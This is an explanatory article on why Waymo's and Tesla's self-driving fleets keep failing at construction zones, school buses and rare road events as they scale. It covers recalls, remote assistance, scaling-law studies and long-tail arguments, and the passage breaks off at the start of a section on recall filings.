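# Why self-driving cars meet new problems as they scale: construction zones, school zones and rare road events

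## How robotaxis drive, expand and get recalled

A robotaxi is a car for hire with no human driver. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called an automated driving system (ADS). The leading American operator is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, by Waymo's own published count. In November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, partly because some of them had driven into closed freeway lanes, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo had already recalled the fleet in June for driving into freeway roadworks, and had sent out a fix. An earlier recall, in December 2025, concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. Most of the school bus violations now under federal investigation came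 after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is not obvious why a fleet with so much experience failed in situations familiar to any driver, and failed again after a fix.

### From sensors to steering

An ADS drives by repeating a chain of steps that begins with the sensors. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser light to capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings. Cameras detect what signs and traffic lights show. Radar measures how fast things are moving and works in heavy rain, fog or dust. The computer combines these readings with a stored high-definition map, which serves as a kind of memory, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Because the map already contains the permanent road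 layout, the computer can concentrate its processing on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

Roadworks take away much of that advantage because the road no longer matches the map. The car has to work out the real layout from temporary barriers, workers' gestures and cones that may be out of place. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes interpreting such cues in context as a remaining weakness of the technology.

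Software models label what the sensors have picked up, such as a cyclist, a cone or a bus with its stop arm out. The software then predicts what each of the other road users will do next. Next, the planner chooses the car's path and speed, weighing goals that can conflict. For instance, a Waymo car should stay stopped for a school bus with flashing lights, but it should also avoid getting in a bus's way. Waymo described both goals in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle defects and recalls. Finally, a separate onboard system checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

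The industry began with many small models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Waymo now prefers a few large models that learn from great quantities of driving data. It has not adopted a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, arguing that engineers would struggle to trace how such a network reached a decision. Dividing the task into steps also helps engineers diagnose errors. If a car drives into roadworks, the software may have missed the cones, or it may have detected them but ranked another hazard higher, which would need a different repair.

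When the software cannot resolve a situation alone, it sends a request to remote assistance staff, who look at the car's camera and sensor feeds and answer a question or suggest a path. They do not steer. The newsletter Changing Lanes explained that the ADS compares their advice with its own picture of the scene and can reject it. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo told US senator Ed Markey of one exception. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, though by then they had done so only in training.

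In February 2026 about 70 of these assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That is about one stop every 200 miles over 33.3 million miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which questioned seven companies in 2026, concluded that the industry still relies on such workers to get through difficult situations. People disagree about whether this amounts to remote driving. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, considers that the wrong question, because what matters is whether the car and the remote staff together are acceptably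 safe. On a freeway, a human answer can easily come too late, because a car doing 65 miles an hour covers more than 900 feet in ten seconds.

### Where the cars may drive

Each robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) has an operational design domain: the places, road types, speeds and weather in which the company and its regulators allow it to drive. The car needs no human driver within those limits but should not operate outside them. Companies start with a small domain and widen it.

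Robotaxi services expand most visibly by adding territory. Waymo was serving 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). That same week it began adding nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). Regulators can approve new areas well before service starts there. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees paid passenger service in the state, approved an expansion covering 18 counties, and Hubbard notes that Waymo planned to open the new areas gradually.

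Expanding to new types of road takes longer. Waymo first drove freeways with a safety driver, an employee behind the wheel who could take over. In 2024 it began running cars without one on Phoenix freeways, first with employees as passengers and later with paying customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Fox News reported that freeway rides opened to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area in November 2025. The first recall over freeway roadworks came seven months later.

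Speed depends largely on the type of road, and higher speed can make a manageable situation dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. Floodwater in San Antonio had swept away one of its cars, with no passengers inside. Waymo did not yet have a software repair, so it narrowed the cars' operating domain by tightening the weather limits and updating the maps. Every affected car had these changes by April 20, 2026, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement.

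Narrowing the domain is the quick response when a proper repair will take time, but it does not always work. On November 6, 2026, Waymo changed the domain so that its cars would meet fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more of its cars drove into lanes that road crews had coned off, according to Infobae.

### How fast the fleet has grown

Waymo passed one million driverless miles, which it calls rider-only miles, in January 2023 (Waymo, *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, 2023). The total had reached 127 million by the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). The school-bus fault appeared that month. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, including about 50 million miles driven from April through June, or roughly a million every two days. In late October Alphabet's chief executive,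 Sundar Pichai, put the autonomous total above 300 million (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles account for 89 percent of the miles that Waymo counted through June 2026, and Atlanta for about 3 percent. A company can therefore have a large national total but little experience in a particular city.

Waymo's trips have also multiplied, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and to 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026. Ride counts understate how much the cars are on the road because they leave out driving without riders, when the cars still encounter traffic cones and school buses. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles that quarter had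 no rider aboard.

Recall filings are the best guide to the number of cars. One recall covered 1,212 cars running software from before November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025). The school-bus recall of December 2025 covered 3,067, and the count in November 2026 was 4,488, about 46% more.

Other companies are smaller in the United States or work elsewhere. Amazon's Zoox has launched in Las Vegas with a boxy vehicle of its own design. Tesla has more than 1,300 cars and announced in early December 2026 that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles under human supervision. China's Baidu runs Apollo Go, whose remote staff, unlike Waymo's, can drive the cars.

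### What a recall does

In a software recall, the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA that a piece of software has a safety defect. The notice is called a Part 573 report, after the federal regulation that requires it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing on the first freeway recall, is typical. Waymo listed 3,871 cars and estimated that 100 percent had the defect, as expected when every car runs the same software. It described the defect in a single sentence, which attributes it to the planner's priorities, a failure to recognise the construction zone, or both. The box for the cause is blank. A chronology of internal meetings follows, ending on June 8, 2026, when the company's Safety Board decided on a recall. The last part describes the remedy, a set of software updates that Waymo began installing on June 16 and finished by June 29.

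NHTSA then acknowledges the recall by letter, gives it a number and publishes it. In its letter on the 2025 recall over roadway barriers, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it had to file eight quarterly progress reports, and that the law forbids a manufacturer to sell a product with a known safety defect or bring it into interstate commerce until the manufacturer has applied the remedy. NHTSA did not tell Waymo in the letter to stop operating its cars. Manufacturers ordinarily also write to owners and dealers, but Waymo has no one to notify because it owns every car.

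A recalled robotaxi usually stays in service because the fix reaches the car as a software update, often before the company files the recall report. Waymo had repaired every car in the barrier recall by December 26, 2024, more than four months before it filed the report. It finished installing the school-bus fix on November 17, 2025 and filed on December 10. In the freeway recall of November 2026, Waymo filed while it was still developing the remedy. It therefore kept its cars off freeways but continued to run them on city streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company described the two recalls it filed that month as "standard steps" in refining its technology.

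NHTSA can also open a recall query to investigate whether a remedy worked. It opened one in November 2026 into nearly 3,000 Waymo cars over the school-bus violations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents, states their probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not issue rules or order recalls. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists two ongoing Waymo cases, both from January 2026. In one, a car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. In the other, a car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica.

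States decide whether robotaxis may drive on public roads. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also restrict where they go. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" but let it keep driving on city streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The ban is much less targeted than a recall, because it keeps Waymo's cars off the freeways entirely until the company shows that they can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

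### Rare events, edge cases and four views

Engineers use "the long tail" to mean the many road situations that are each rare but together common. A fleet's exposure to one of these situations is how often its cars encounter it, and exposure rises as the fleet drives more miles. A situation that occurs once in ten million miles would probably not have come up in Waymo's first million. At four million miles a week, the pace Waymo reported in February 2026, it would come up every two or three weeks on average.

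An edge case is a situation at or beyond the limits of what engineers designed and tested a system to handle. Edge cases can be common, because how often a situation occurs is separate from how well the software handles it. A lane closed by cones can be beyond the limits of an automated driving system even if thousands of human drivers pass one every day. People often use the term for anything rare, though, and Waymo mentions edge cases and the rarest events together.

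People interpret the recalls in four ways. The most optimistic expect faults to become rarer as the cars drive more miles, because engineers can use the data from each failure to correct it. Others think rare events never run out, so a growing fleet will keep meeting situations nobody prepared it for. A third group argues that roadworks and school buses are ordinary road conditions, which a company should master before it carries passengers. A fourth group accepts that the failures happen but cares more about how often the cars crash and injure people, compared with human drivers, than about how often they break traffic rules.

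## The view that driving data will close the gaps

People who expect more driving to fix these faults argue that the company that drives the most should find its software's weaknesses soonest, because engineers often learn that their software mishandles a rare event only when one of their cars encounters it. Once the company has corrected a weakness, it can install the correction on every car. Waymo argues that driverless miles are essential to this process because they reveal "novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over." In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026).

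Researchers who work on learned driving also argue that software trained on driving data is easier to extend to new situations than hand-written rules. When Alex Kendall started the self-driving software company Wayve in 2017, most rival systems were huge bodies of hand-written code meant to cover every possible case, such as a double-parked car, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Such rules are hard to write when the right action depends on the circumstances. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), gave the example of a car that crosses into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. An engineer writing a rule for this would have to specify how bad it is to drive through water compared with facing oncoming traffic. A model that learns from human drivers can learn the trade-off from examples. Engineers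 can then cover a new situation by adding recordings of it, which a large fleet produces as it drives.

### From an odd event to a software release

Before a company can learn from a robotaxi driving past a row of cones into a closed lane, a person or program has to notice the mistake. Waymo uses software called the Critic, which reviews the millions of miles its cars drive each week and flags driving that looks unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable. Riders and local residents also report problems. Tesla uses triggers, which save a recording when certain conditions occur, and small neural networks that each look for one type of scene. It also compares its driving model's predictions with what happened next, since a large mismatch can indicate something unusual. Tesla has to be selective because the supply of driving data, which Elluswamy put at 500 years of driving, is more than the company could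 ever store.

One recording is seldom enough to retrain a model, so engineers search the logs for similar ones. For the closed lane, they would want the fleet's other encounters with cones on fast roads, including those that went well. Labelling software then marks what each recording contains, such as which objects are cones and which lane they close. The software has the whole recording, so it can use later parts of the scene that the car had not yet seen when it had to act. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company also generates a better response to the flagged event, perhaps an earlier lane change, and uses it as a training example.

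Engineers then retrain the models. Waymo's most capable models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. It also runs its driving software in a simulator that rewards or penalises each action, so the software can improve by trial and error without putting anyone at risk.

Before a release, Waymo tests the new behaviour in simulation, uses the Critic to check it, and applies a safety framework to decide whether any unreasonable risk remains. Tesla also replays old failures with new software. Elluswamy showed one in which a car had driven too close to a pedestrian. In the replay with the newer network, the car began to move over as soon as the pedestrian came out from behind another car. If the tests go well, the company sends the update to the fleet and the cycle starts again.

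A human driver who misreads a lane closure may do better the next time, but other drivers learn nothing from it, and each new driver starts from the beginning. Drivers also can't search a million strangers' near misses for ones like their own, or replay last year's mistake to check that they would now avoid it. Waymo, by contrast, updated its whole fleet within two weeks in June 2026. But a mistake in an update also reaches the whole fleet, as happened with the school-bus fault.

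### What Waymo's scaling study measured

The loop corrects faults that someone has found. Some people who hold this view go further and claim that driving software improves predictably as companies add data and computing power, even in situations nobody has singled out. The main evidence is *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study by Waymo's own researchers. It used 447,000 hours of driving, covering 5.6 million miles, all done by safety drivers. The researchers trained 84 models to predict from five seconds of traffic how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers trained them with seven amounts of computing, the largest more than 100 times the smallest.

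The prediction error fell roughly as a power law of the computing used, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by about the same proportion. Baniodeh and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a given amount of computing, *C*, between a larger model and more data. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of training examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and train on about 2.8 times as many examples.

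At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it relied more on data. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model has to see a great deal of it to learn the less common manoeuvres.

A pure power law would let the error shrink towards zero. The measurements fitted better with a constant added:

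*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *L*∞

Here *L* is the error, *b* is negative, and *L*∞ is a floor that extra computing does not lower. Some of the floor may come from real uncertainty about what other people will do, but the researchers' leading explanations are a limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simple scene descriptions given to the models.

Lower prediction error does not necessarily mean better driving. An open-loop test only compares a model's predicted path with the path in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a simulated car, so a small error at one moment changes the situation at the next. Baniodeh and colleagues ran 30-second closed-loop tests and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures also fell as computing increased. The researchers cautioned that their range of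 computing was too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance, and they did no tests on the road.

Waymo described the result more confidently to the public in *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which took the simulations to suggest that more data and computing can improve performance in the real world. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence about closed lanes. A simulated car would have passed if it drove into an empty closed lane at about the human driver's pace and hit nothing. The published list of the models' inputs includes the road layout, traffic lights and the movements of road users, but does not mention cones or barriers. The study also included no driverless miles, so it cannot support Waymo's claim that those are the most valuable kind.

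### How the average can hide a rare failure

Under a power law, each successive halving of the error takes more data than the last. Suppose that error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of minus 0.3, an exponent chosen for illustration. Halving the error then takes ten times as much data. A system that makes 8 errors per thousand test scenes after 10 million miles would make 4 after 100 million, 2 after a billion and 1 after 10 billion. Waymo's total driverless mileage slightly more than doubled between September 2025 and June 2026, which with this exponent would reduce the error by about a fifth.

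Waymo has multiplied its miles for years, and a fleet that keeps doing so can keep collecting the data that each further improvement requires. The more serious difficulty is that the power law describes average error, which rare situations barely affect.

Engineers call the underlying problem class imbalance, in which some types of example vastly outnumber others in the training data. In a hypothetical set of a million scenes, 1,000 show a freeway lane closed by cones. The software gets 2 percent of the ordinary scenes and half of the closures wrong, for a total of 20,480 errors. More training then halves the errors on ordinary scenes but doesn't reduce those on closures. The total falls by almost 50 percent, to 10,490, although the software still gets half of the closures wrong. If engineers had instead eliminated only the closure errors, the total would have fallen by just 2.4 percent.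 Training that simply minimises average error therefore gives closures little weight.

Companies can counter this by giving rare scenes more weight than they have on the road. Baniodeh and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues, who trained driving models on 4 million human demonstrations and reported significant gains from including more long-tail scenarios. Tesla has the same problem when it tests its software. Elluswamy said that a random sample of the fleet's data would be mostly "boring highway driving", so the company has to assemble balanced test sets, which he called very tedious work.

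The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, as this view would predict. But a crash rate is an average, so it can improve while the cars continue to mishandle closed lanes, particularly if nobody gets hurt.

### Tesla's ten billion miles

Tesla's strategy is to collect data from cars its customers already own. Many of these customers pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road. Tesla can gather rare scenes from these trips and from manual driving. It uses them to train a single network that turns camera images into steering, the kind of system Waymo rejected. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai objected that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button.

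Before Musk set the target of 10 billion miles, he had indicated that 6 billion would be enough, according to Electrek. Tesla's customers had nearly reached that earlier figure by the end of September 2025. They passed 10 billion in about May 2026, when they were adding some 29 million miles a day, according to Tesla's figures in Carscoops. In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still carried the warning that FSD requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous." The company now expects the first customers' cars to join its robotaxi service around the second quarter of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Musk said only that the 10 billion miles were needed, not that they would be enough, but the figure has been a poor forecast of when the problem would be solved.

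By July 2026, Tesla was giving rides in its own cars without a safety driver in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, while its Bay Area cars still carried one. Tesla had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles by late July and a million by September 3, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone*. The total was nearly two million when Tesla reported its results on October 21, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026), and Texas had by then authorised 811 Tesla cars to operate without a driver. The Austin fleet of Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals, grew from fewer than 40 to more than 300 in about a month, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows*.

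Elluswamy told analysts in October that Tesla had a clear path to millions of vehicles. He also said the main obstacles were still technological but might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027. Tesla was still planning to extend the service to faster roads, more kinds of weather and all hours of the day. The company reported no notable incidents up to its July update, but 380,000 miles driven under these limits provide little evidence about rare events.

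### Many miles or richer ones

Tesla's customers drive 29 million miles a day, so they cover Waymo's entire driverless total to the end of June in a little over nine days. Yet Waymo has by far the larger driverless service, so the number of miles alone doesn't determine which company is ahead.

Part of the explanation is probably that supervised miles contain less of what a driverless car needs. When an FSD user takes over before a lane closure, perhaps out of dissatisfaction with the car or just caution, the recording doesn't show what the software would have done in the next five seconds. If the user changes lanes a quarter of a mile early out of habit, the software never has to handle the closure. In driverless miles, the software has to deal with the results of its own decisions. Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving to train its software, but it now has far more driverless miles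 than manual ones, and it maintains that no amount of driving with a test driver can replace driverless miles.

Miles can also differ measurably in value. In a smaller experiment within the scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, leaving out the car that made the recording. Ten miles of this observed driving were worth about two or three miles that included the car's own driver. The experiment did not compare supervised with driverless miles, but it is a reason not to add up different kinds of mile as though they were the same.

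Having more data is still an advantage for the rarest events. A situation that occurs once in ten million miles would come up about 1,000 times in 10 billion miles, but only about 27 times in 271 million. Tesla can collect examples of how people handled such a situation long before Waymo's cars have met it often enough to learn much from it.

The comparison cannot show how much of Waymo's lead comes from data, because Waymo also has lidar, radar, detailed maps and a project that began in 2009, and any of these could account for part of the difference. But the comparison does count against the simplest version of the view, that progress depends on total miles driven. Waymo's own record counts against a more refined version, that driverless miles are enough. Waymo has more of them than any other company in the United States, but California barred it from the state's freeways.

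### Noticing, labelling and training for the right goal

Critics can accept that training on driving data improves the software and still doubt that more miles will provide the data it needs. An event improves the software only if the company notices it, labels it correctly and trains the software toward a goal that takes such events into account.

If a car enters a closed lane and leaves without touching anything, there is no crash report, and the passenger may not complain. The Critic is meant to catch such mistakes, but Waymo builds it and the driving software from the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. If that model misreads an odd arrangement of cones as an open lane, the car may drive in and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Waymo recognises the general danger, and has written that the driving software risks "grading its own homework" without a discerning Critic.

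Labels can go wrong in a similar way. If labelling software marks a closed lane as open, it will repeat the mistake in every similar recording, and retraining on those labels will reinforce it. When a system learns by imitating people, the human driver's actions serve as the labels, so the system can learn bad habits along with good ones.

The training goal may be the hardest of these to fix, because correct data do not fix it. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, by the Waymo engineer Vanhoucke, warned that models which copy expert drivers can end up "optimizing an incomplete or mis-specified objective." Copying rewards a model for resembling human driving overall, and closed lanes are a tiny part of that driving. The same problem can arise in the planner, whose priorities Waymo named as a possible cause of the freeway fault in June 2026. More recordings of cones would help with recognition,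 but they would do little to correct a planner that detects the cones and gives something else higher priority.

Defenders reply that serious companies do more than accumulate miles. Waymo tunes the Critic to check for compliance with traffic law as well as for collisions, so it should flag a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything. Riders and residents also report problems, including ones the system cannot detect. Engineers can use rewards in simulation to train for goals that the car would not learn by imitation alone, and the separate onboard check can still block a bad path. Waymo also concedes that it cannot find every edge case on the road. It reports adding billions of simulated miles, partly to prepare for events its cars have not encountered (Waymo, 2026).

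For events missing from the driving data, Waymo uses a model trained with Google's Gemini, which adds general knowledge from outside driving. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, but the model can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn around or take another route. Waymo says such models are too slow to control the car in real time, so they can only provide input to the faster software that does.

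This is a reasonable reply, but it makes mileage less important. If success depends on the Critic, the labels and the training goals, then a high mileage total shows only that a company has had many chances to learn. A better test is whether a fault stays corrected after the company has found it. Waymo's cars drove into coned-off freeway lanes again in November 2026, five months after the first recall. The company had already seen this failure, so lack of exposure cannot fully explain it. A defender could answer that the November closures looked different from the earlier ones, but that would mean the software had learned to handle particular closures rather than to recognize closed lanes in general.

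## The view that rare events never run out

Waymo already knew its cars could drive into closed lanes when they did it again. People who think rare events never run out worry more about failures no one has seen yet, and they expect new ones to keep appearing even if every fix works.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a company may never reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure if surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that rare events together make up a large share of the risk. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he compares training on road data to studying a million lottery tickets to learn what the lottery pays. The sample would almost certainly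 contain no jackpot winner.

Many of these events involve only ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding up the pole, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on how they relate to each other. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene, such as whether it is raining or whether someone is standing in the road, can combine in more than a million ways.

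### Two worlds with the same number of hazards

Whether a fleet eventually stops meeting new kinds of hazard depends on how many kinds there are and how rare each one is. In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a hazard every 1,000 miles on average. World A has 1,000 kinds of hazard and World B has a million. In both, engineers permanently fix each kind once any car in the fleet has met it.

| | World A | World B |
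|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| How often a car meets each kind | once per million miles | once per billion miles |
| Hazards of all kinds | one per 1,000 miles | one per 1,000 miles |
| Kinds still unseen after 10 million miles | about 0.05 | about 990,000 |
| Average distance to the next new kind | 22 million miles | 1,010 miles |

After 10 million miles, both fleets have met about 10,000 hazards. The fleet in World A has met each kind about ten times and has almost nothing left to discover. The fleet in World B has fixed nearly 10,000 kinds of hazard, but 99 percent remain, so its cars are hardly safer than when they started. Early on, a company would have to look at repeated hazards, rather than its hazard rate, to tell which world it was in. Repeats soon become common in World A but stay scarce in World B.

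Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a harsher version of this comparison. He supposed that a fleet met an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average and then drove a billion test miles. If there were 100 equally common kinds of surprise, the fleet would meet each about ten times. If there were 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, it would meet only 1 percent of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

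In World B, a fleet that had driven Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would have yet to encounter about 76 percent of the hazards. It would need 10 billion miles to encounter the same share of hazards as in 10 million miles in World A. At four million miles a week, Waymo would take about 48 years to drive that far. Tesla's customers have already done so while supervising the software, but in Koopman's harsher example, even 10 billion miles would leave about 90 percent of the kinds of hazard unseen.

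### Fewer surprises per mile, more per week

Real hazards differ in how often they occur. Suppose a fleet meets one kind of hazard *r* times per mile on average, and that the encounters are independent of one another. The chance that the fleet has not met it after *N* miles is exp(−*rN*). An encounter counts as a surprise only if it is the first of its kind, so this hazard contributes *r* exp(−*rN*) surprises per mile. Adding up all the kinds gives the rate of first-time events:

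*F*(*N*) = Σ *r* exp(−*rN*)

Common hazards soon drop out of the sum because the fleet has already met them. Extremely rare ones each add little because *r* is so small. Hazards that occur about once every *N* miles contribute most, so the new hazards met by a fleet that has driven 100 million miles are mostly those that occur about once in 100 million miles. The number of hazards that rare determines how fast the rate of new ones declines.

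In a power-law tail, the number of kinds grows by a fixed factor each time the frequency falls by a fixed factor. Suppose that ten times as many kinds come into play for every hundredfold drop in frequency. The number of kinds with rates close to *r* is then proportional to *r*^(−3/2), and the sum becomes an integral:

*F*(*N*) ∝ ∫ *r* · *r*^(−3/2) exp(−*rN*) d*r* ∝ 1/√*N*

Surprises per mile therefore fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the total miles driven. After 100 times as many miles, they are ten times rarer. But if the fleet also drives 100 times as many miles each week, it meets ten times as many surprises per week. For example, a fleet that has driven a million miles might meet one surprise per 10,000 miles and drive 10,000 miles a week, so it would meet one surprise a week. By 100 million miles, it would meet one per 100,000 miles but drive a million miles a week,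 so it would meet ten surprises a week.

Each trip would be safer for the passenger, but the company, the police and the newspapers would have more strange incidents to deal with. Waymo is growing fast enough for this to happen. Between May 2023 and March 2026, its weekly rides rose fiftyfold, and its total driverless miles grew from at least 1 million to about 221 million. If surprises per mile fell with the square root of total miles, they would have fallen at most fifteenfold. If weekly miles grew roughly as fast as rides, surprises per week would have more than tripled. Surprises per week would start to fall once the fleet stopped growing.

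Nobody has shown that road hazards follow this curve. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide about the real world. The closest evidence is in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), which reports that a simple power-law formula fits the tail of risky driving in datasets from several continents, including Waymo's. But that study measured how extreme driving behaviour gets, not how many kinds of hazard exist.

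The formula also assumes the rates stay the same, but they change whenever a company enters a new city or a new type of road. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of flooded road once per 100 million miles in Phoenix but once per 100,000 miles in San Antonio. After 50 million miles in Phoenix, the fleet would probably not have seen it yet. In San Antonio, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would meet it about once a week. Expansion can therefore produce a burst of new problems even if the total number of hazards is modest, as in World A. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to count first-time events per mile within a fixed area, such as the streets Waymo has served in Phoenix for years.

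### The curse of rarity

Koopman's argument is mostly about hazards that are missing from the data. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that a model learns little from rare events even when the data contain some. They attribute this to a far more extreme form of class imbalance, compounded by the vast number of variables in driving, and consider it inessential whether the distribution has a long tail.

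A model learns by adjusting its parameters, a little at a time, in the direction that its training examples suggest will improve it. This direction is called the gradient, and each batch of examples gives only a noisy estimate of it. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing to the gradient on average, and that safety-critical events make up a fraction *p* of the data. Liu and Feng proved that, under a further assumption about the size of the gradients, the noise (measured as variance) is at least 1/*p* times greater when the estimate uses all the data than when it uses only the critical events:

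variance with all data ≥ (1/*p*) × variance with critical events only

If only one example in a million matters, the variance is at least a million times greater. Averaging reduces variance only in proportion to the number of examples, so engineers would need at least a million times as many to get an equally clear signal. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/*p*.

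Liu and Feng also assume that gradients are typically about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. They expect this to be roughly true mainly at the start of training, so the factor of a million is not a prediction for a finished model. Their practical warning, which depends less on this assumption, is that standard methods for rebalancing training data usually cope with imbalances of up to about 1,000 to one, while safety-critical perception often involves imbalances above a million to one. The problem also gets worse as cars get safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

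This explains a recurring fault, such as the one with closed lanes, better than Koopman's argument about unseen hazards does. One remedy is to pick out the important recordings, as Tesla's triggers and Waymo's Critic try to do. Liu and Feng point out that someone must first define which events are critical, and that there is little theory to guide the choice. They also suggest building models that reason better from limited data and preventing dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors that warn the car.

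Both camps have since moved away from trying to cover every case. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which Liu and Feng co-wrote, argues that proving a car safe in every scenario is impractical and proposes proving instead that the remaining risk is below a set threshold. Koopman also asks whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the rest, which he thinks is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He adds that retraining on a known edge case sometimes fails, and suspects that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from large end-to-end models. Even Mobileye, a supplier with data from millions of cars, expects diminishing returns on rare cases from adding more data and computing power, though it also promotes its own tools for finding the failures that matter.

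### A towed truck, a pole, gates and floods

Koopman predicted in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that each tenfold growth in a fleet would turn a new set of rare events into real problems. Waymo's recall filings allow a rough check of this prediction, because they show what went wrong and how many cars the company had at the time.

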